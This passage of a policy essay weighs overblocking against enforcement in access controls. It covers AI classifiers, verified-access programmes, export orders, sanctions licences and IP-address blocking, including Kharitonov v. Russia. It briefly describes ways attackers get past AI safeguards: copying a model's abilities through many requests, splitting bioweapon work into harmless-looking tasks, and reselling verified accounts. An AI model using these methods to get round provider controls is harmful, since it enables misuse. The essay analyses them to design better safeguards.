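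Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often that option. A closed model that the control does not cover can serve the same purpose, so the June 2026 order on Fable 5 probably prevented little of the misuse that prompted it.

Suppose the operator in the score model has 100 targets among its 1,000,000 customers. With a cut-off of 1, it blocks 84 targets and about 159,000 lawful customers. If each target would have done $100,000 of harm and each lawful customer loses $5, the control prevents $8.4 million of harm at a cost of about $0.8 million. If an open model would let the targets do 90% of that harm anyway, the benefit falls to $0.84 million, barely more than the cost.

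But lawful customers can switch to an open model too. If switching avoids 90% of their losses, the cost falls to about $0.08 million and the benefit is again roughly ten times as large. The effect of open models therefore depends on which group can switch more easily. Attackers may have an advantage, because they do not need a legal department's permission and may prefer a model without safeguards. Among lawful customers, a hospital could take months to approve a replacement, while a programmer who wants help with a small bug may barely notice the difference.

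Some controls remain useful even when open models are available. Running a very large open model takes expensive hardware, so controls on chips and cloud services could still limit heavy use, though a single attack might need little computing power. If only one closed model has a dangerous ability, restricting that model may prevent a great deal of harm until an open model has the same ability. A given false positive rate is therefore easier to justify during that period than afterwards.

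Copying could shorten the period. Suppose ten companies try to copy a closed model's abilities, and the provider has an 84% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Anthropic warns that a company could then release its copy openly, giving its abilities to people who had never got past the provider's controls. The copy may be weaker than the original, and making it requires a long series of requests, which gives the provider more chances to detect the copying. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if software companies used it to fix vulnerabilities that attackers would otherwise exploit.

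## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost in enforcement?

Some safeguards hardly hinder enforcement, such as telling people that they are blocked or checking who else uses an address before blocking it. Exemptions, size thresholds and verified access can spare many more people, but targets can pose as the people these measures protect.

### Why companies leave exemptions unused

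When an exemption is written into law, companies know which business they may continue. US sanctions on Iran allow two kinds of exemption. A specific licence lets one applicant do particular business, but Access Now notes that applying is slow and expensive and may fail. A general licence lets everyone do a category of business without applying. General License D-1, for example, allowed companies to sell Iranians tools and services for personal communication.

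Many companies did not use D-1 because they feared penalties and banks were reluctant to carry the payments. Amir Rashidi also told the Center for Human Rights in Iran that D-1 was out of date because it dated from when online communication mostly meant email.

GitHub applied for a specific licence instead. According to Rashidi, getting it took two years and the work of lawyers and engineers, who had to show that Iranians needed the service. Since 2021 the licence has covered public and private services, free and paid, for individuals and organisations in Iran. GitHub warns that the companies processing its payments may still block payments from Iran. GitHub's AI programming assistant, Copilot, remains unavailable in Iran without separate authorisation.

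The licence helped GitHub restore services that it had restricted in 2019. But Rashidi doubted that other companies would follow without outside pressure. In 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the US Treasury expanded the general licence and renamed it D-2. GitHub predicted that this would "open the door" for other platforms, though it is unclear how many used the new licence. Access Now argues that governments should build such exemptions into sanctions from the start instead of waiting for a public outcry.

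The Iranian government could exploit the licence by having its programmers sign up as private individuals. GitHub prohibits use on behalf of the government, but it determines users' locations from IP addresses and payment history, which do not reveal their employers. The licence probably weakens enforcement only slightly, since Iranians could use GitHub's public repositories before it was granted.

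### Verified access for professionals

AI providers have begun to create their own exemptions by relaxing safeguards for customers who show who they are and why they need help with dual-use work.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users face fewer obstacles when using existing models for security work. Those in the highest tiers can also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can help analyse software without its source code. OpenAI says it still forbids stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

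Anthropic runs separate programmes for security teams and biologists. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". Anthropic limits its most capable model in both fields to vetted organisations, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
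|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals, or companies for their teams | Identity check for individuals; further vetting for the most permissive models |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply; a suitable research purpose |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Security teams | Vetting; for Mythos models, 30-day data retention by default |
| Anthropic, biology | Life sciences researchers | Vetting; for Mythos models, 30-day data retention by default |

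Neither company seems to publish how long approval takes. OpenAI automates identity checks for individuals, so some decisions may be quick. Biology applications probably take longer, because OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a purpose that fits the institution's mission and warns that incomplete information may cause delays. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

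These conditions exclude people whose work is lawful but hard to document. A retired virologist has no institution to vouch for them, and a student may have no authority to apply on a university's behalf. The retention rule is awkward for a hospital that has promised patients not to store their data with outside companies. Anthropic plans to run its monitoring on data that stays in the customer's storage. Until then, eligible cybersecurity customers can keep existing zero-retention arrangements for Mythos 5.2. This exception does not appear to cover biologists, however. OpenAI also warns of limits for customers who store no data with it or who use its models through another company's platform.

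Even successful applicants give up some privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of an identity document, a photograph or video of the user, and measurements of their face.

Verified access can unblock many legitimate users, but it can also let more attackers through. Suppose 10,000 biologists and 100 attackers use a model whose classifier blocks 90% of the biologists and 95% of the attackers. The provider then verifies 70% of the biologists and 5% of the attackers and lifts the block for them. The number of blocked biologists falls from 9,000 to 2,700, while the number of attackers who get through rises from 5 to about 10. Whether this is a good trade depends on what five more attackers could do with the model.

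The attackers who pass vetting may be the most dangerous. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state can supply a real laboratory, real scientists and a plausible research purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* illustrates that scientific credentials don't guarantee good intent, and points out that someone can also divide a dangerous project into dozens of tasks that look harmless.

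*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI in biology, therefore combines identity checks with continued monitoring. It argues that identity checks alone miss gradual misuse, while monitoring alone cannot establish who was responsible. The proposal relies on the vetting that research institutions already do through hiring, training and ethics review. This would save applicants some paperwork but would not help the retired virologist.

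Attackers can also steal or rent a verified account. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret key held in a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who do not comply return to standard access. The requirement makes a stolen password much less useful, but a member could still resell access by logging in and passing on other people's requests.

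### Rerouting instead of refusal

Professionals who cannot get verified may still get some help if the provider passes their requests to a weaker model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

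A difference of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it is an average over many kinds of science. If safeguards affected only one task in 50 and cut the success rate on those tasks by 35 points, the average would fall by the same 0.7 points. A virologist who did only such tasks would face the full 35-point drop. Rerouting also did not always keep work going. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that some of Fable 5's users had sessions stop partway through a task.

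Rerouting a target's requests to a weaker model weakens enforcement to the extent that the target can still use that model. Rerouting is therefore a good substitute for refusal when only the stronger model has the dangerous ability. If both models have it, the provider must refuse the request or accept the risk.

GitHub offers a limited service in Crimea, where it has no licence to offer its full one. People there can use public repositories for free but not private ones. Organisations with free accounts keep full use of their public repositories, while those that paid may have theirs reduced to read-only archives. An internet provider that blocks an IP address cannot offer this kind of partial access.

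### Thresholds and end dates

The higher a size threshold is, the more easily a large target can get under it by splitting its orders. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100 chips a year per buyer. A company that wanted 32,000 chips for a very large training run could have split the order among 19 shell companies, whereas a limit of eight chips would have required 4,000.

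A lower limit would still exempt a university buying one server, but a regional cloud company would need a licence. Regulators can instead keep a higher limit and combine orders from companies with the same owner. They then have to investigate ownership, which is part of the work the limit is meant to spare them.

End dates limit how long a mistake lasts. In Italy, Piracy Shield's blocks affected domains for about 320 days on average. Ending each block after 30 days unless the copyright holder showed that the address still carried a pirate stream might have cut that time by as much as 90%. Copyright holders would have had to recheck thousands of addresses a month, but software could do most of this.

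Targets can wait out a block or ban that has an end date. This hardly matters for live football, because few people will pay for a stream of a match that has finished. But a hacker banned for a month may return afterwards, so the ban works better if the provider reviews the account before restoring it.

### Checking who shares an address

In Italy, sparing just 131 of the 10,918 blocked addresses would have kept 508 of the 510 confirmed unrelated sites reachable.

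Sparing every shared address would weaken enforcement more in Spain, where an exemption for Cloudflare alone could have protected more than a third of the pirate streams, by LaLiga's count. Regulators could instead spare a shared address only while the company that runs it removes reported streams quickly, much as LaLiga says it does with hosting companies that cooperate. A company under this pressure might also remove lawful streams to protect its other customers from blocking.

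The check also needs repeating after the block begins, because the target may be able to extend the block to other sites it chooses. In Russia, the owner of a blocked domain could make another website unavailable by pointing the domain at that site's IP address, according to the European Information Society Institute, a Slovak research group.

The institute described this weakness in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2020. Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing shared an IP address with a collection of folk stories about cannabis. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency decided to block the stories. Internet providers blocked the whole address until March 2013, and Kharitonov learned from his readers that his site was blocked.

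Two Moscow courts rejected Kharitonov's complaint, finding that the telecoms regulator had acted within its powers. The Constitutional Court told him to take the matter up with his hosting company. Before the European Court of Human Rights, the Russian government argued that the regulator had warned the hosting company, that Kharitonov could have published elsewhere, and that he could have sued the internet providers. He replied that a new site would lose readers and could be blocked too. Russia also had more than 3,500 internet providers, and the law let each choose whether to block a domain name or its IP address.

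### What the court required

The court ruled for Kharitonov in June 2020. Russian law had not required the regulator to check whether other sites used the address, although it could have listed them with a common online tool. No court or other independent body had approved the block. Nobody had notified the owners of the other sites, and the public register of blocks included neither reasons for the blocks nor instructions for appealing. The Russian judges had also failed to weigh the block's purpose against its effect on those sites.

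The court was less clear about how much collateral harm it would accept from a block that met all these conditions. It held that an agency must ensure a block "strictly targets the illegal content", which, taken literally, would rule out blocking any address with a lawful site on it. But the court also wanted national judges to weigh the collateral effects, which would be pointless if every such effect were forbidden. It found that Russian law lacked basic safeguards, so it did not decide whether the block was necessary.

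The scale of Russia's blocking may have made the decision easier. The European Information Society Institute told the court that 6,335,850 of the 6,522,629 internet resources blocked in June 2017 were collateral victims, which implies that only about 3% were intended targets. Kharitonov put the number at 3.9 million websites for that October. Both figures came from Russia's critics in the case, but the court accepted that the number ran into the millions. ARTICLE 19 (2017), a free-expression group that intervened with EFF, stressed that Russian law allowed such blocks regardless of how many sites shared an address.

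The same reasoning can apply when a site contains some illegal material. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, describes three other judgments against Russia from the same day, in cases that included blocks on whole websites because of a single page or file.

Spain and Italy belong to the same human rights convention. Spain's football blocks rest on a court order, which meets one of the conditions that Russia failed to meet. Italy's Piracy Shield seems harder to defend, because it has no prior review and its blocklist is secret. Enforcers can fairly object that a full hearing would take longer than a football match, but an automated search for other sites at the address to be blocked would be faster, and a court could review the block afterwards.

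### Notice and appeals

ARTICLE 19 and EFF told the European court that France and the United Kingdom had established a right to notice, under which people who try to open a blocked site should reach a page explaining how to challenge the blocking order. Encryption makes this difficult because browsers normally reject such substitute pages. A public tool for looking up blocked sites avoids this problem if it gives the reasons for each block and people know about it.

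Notice can help targets by confirming that a control has detected them, though a pirate or a smuggler will usually discover this anyway when the stream or shipment stops. Notice harms enforcement more if it explains which clue revealed the target. A provider can avoid this by naming the rule it applied and keeping secret how it detected the target.

Telling people they have been blocked may also reduce harm more than speeding up appeals. Suppose an operator wrongly blocks 1,000 people and 500 of them appeal. Those 500 all win after 60 days, and the others stay blocked for a year.

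| Change | People who appeal | Days per appeal | Total days of wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 60 | 212,500 |
| Faster appeals | 500 | 2 | 183,500 |
| Better notice | 900 | 60 | 90,500 |
| Both | 900 | 2 | 38,300 |

Cutting the wait from 60 days to two reduces the harm by only 14%, because it doesn't help people who never appeal. Persuading 400 more people to appeal reduces it by 57%.

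Appeals take staff time, and guilty users can file them too. Anthropic received 398,000 in the first half of 2026. If each took a reviewer ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, or more than 70 full-time staff. Requiring proof of identity would deter some false appeals, but also some honest ones. GitHub asks users appealing a sanctions restriction for information showing that it does not apply to them, which puts the burden of proof on people it may have restricted by mistake.

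An operator limits the risk to enforcement by keeping a block in place until it decides the appeal, but even a short wait can harm someone who depends on the service. A provider could give such users limited access while they wait, perhaps to a weaker model.

### Protecting service and penalising refusal

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, but a government could prevent some of them by shielding companies from penalties when they serve a prohibited customer despite reasonable checks. Rashidi suggested "letters of comfort", in which the US government would assure a company that particular sales were lawful. The Treasury's 2024 guidance on Cuba offers more general protection by letting companies reasonably rely on what customers tell them.

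Targets can exploit this protection by lying. If a company may accept a customer's word that he is not a government official, an official can simply deny being one. Governments can withdraw the protection when a company ignores obvious warning signs, but if they define those signs too vaguely, cautious companies will start refusing people again.

Another approach is to make companies pay for refusing lawful customers. The company that earns $200 per customer and faces a $500,000 penalty refuses any group with more than 1 prohibited customer in 2,500. If it also owed $800 to each lawful customer it refused, it would serve the group until about 1 in 500 were prohibited. It would turn away fewer lawful customers, but it would also serve more prohibited ones. It might also leave the country if that avoided both payments.

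Liability for overblocking would have to fall on whoever chose the blocking method. Russian internet providers were obeying an order, but the Russian government wanted Kharitonov to sue them or his hosting company. A provider that must pay for blocking too little or too much, but has no say in what to block, can do little to reduce either error. A regulator or copyright holder that had to pay for cutting off lawful sites would have a reason to check for them first.

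The compensation in Kharitonov's case was probably too small and too late to have this effect. According to Access Now's *Kharitonov v. Russia*, the court ordered Russia to pay €12,000 more than seven years after the block. If the owners of all 6.3 million resources in the institute's count had won the same amount, Russia would have owed about €76 billion. Few owners will sue over a small loss, so liability is unlikely to have much effect unless victims can claim together or receive a fixed sum without proving what they lost.

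### Is there similar review for AI providers and export orders?

The judgment against Russia concerned a state-ordered block. When an AI company bans an account or blocks a request under its own rules, the user can usually appeal only to the company. The user may be able to sue over the contract, but under terms the company wrote.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European court, recommended in 2016 that blocking and filtering by private companies should also be lawful and proportionate, and that people should be able to challenge restrictions in court. The judgment quotes this recommendation, which is guidance to governments and does not bind AI companies. Applying it to every refused request would be impractical, since a large provider may refuse thousands a day. Independent review makes more sense for account bans and for the rules that a classifier enforces.

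The US export order of June 2026 lacked several safeguards the European court wanted. It took effect immediately, without a court's approval or a published assessment of who would lose access. The United States does not belong to the European convention, so European users of Claude Fable 5 could not have sued the US in that court.

Legion, a legal software company, sued in the United States 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A restriction that lasts less than three weeks can do most of its harm before a judge rules on it. An assessment beforehand, or a rule that such orders lapse within days unless a court extends them, would offer more protection than a lawsuit. In an emergency, the government could still act first and justify the order afterwards.

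### What operators would need to publish

Courts and customers can judge whether a control is proportionate only if they know how often it goes wrong. The Council of Europe's recommendation asks states to disclose which sites they have blocked, the legal basis and the right to appeal. That would help the owner of a blocked site, but calculating an error rate requires other figures, which depend on the control:

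| Control | Mistakes to count | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Address block | Unrelated sites cut off, and for how long | All lawful sites available in the country |
| Safety classifier | Harmless requests refused or rerouted | All harmless requests in the same field |
| Identity check | Lawful applicants who fail or give up | All lawful applicants |
| Account ban | Lawful accounts closed | All lawful accounts |
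| Chip licence | Lawful orders refused, withdrawn or delayed | All lawful orders that need a licence |

A blind review of about 2,400 randomly chosen blocks is enough to estimate the share that were wrongful to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If a provider bans 50,000 accounts and the reviewers judge 20% of the sample to be lawful, about 10,000 of the bans were mistakes and precision is 80%. If the provider has 10 million lawful accounts, the false positive rate is 0.1%.

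The same method does not work for underblocking, because targets are too rare. In a service that has let through 5 targets and almost 990,000 lawful customers, a random sample of 2,400 has about a 1% chance of including a target. The provider would have to test the control instead, for example by asking its own staff to pose as attackers and counting how many get through.

An average over all users would hide the groups that suffer most, so providers should also publish rates by field, country and type of customer. For verified-access programmes, they should also report how many people applied, how many they approved and how long decisions took. Figures this detailed could show attackers where a control is weakest, since a field with few blocks may have weak screening. Publishing them in broad categories, after a delay of several months, would reduce that risk. Outside auditors could see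 the full figures sooner, under a duty of confidentiality.
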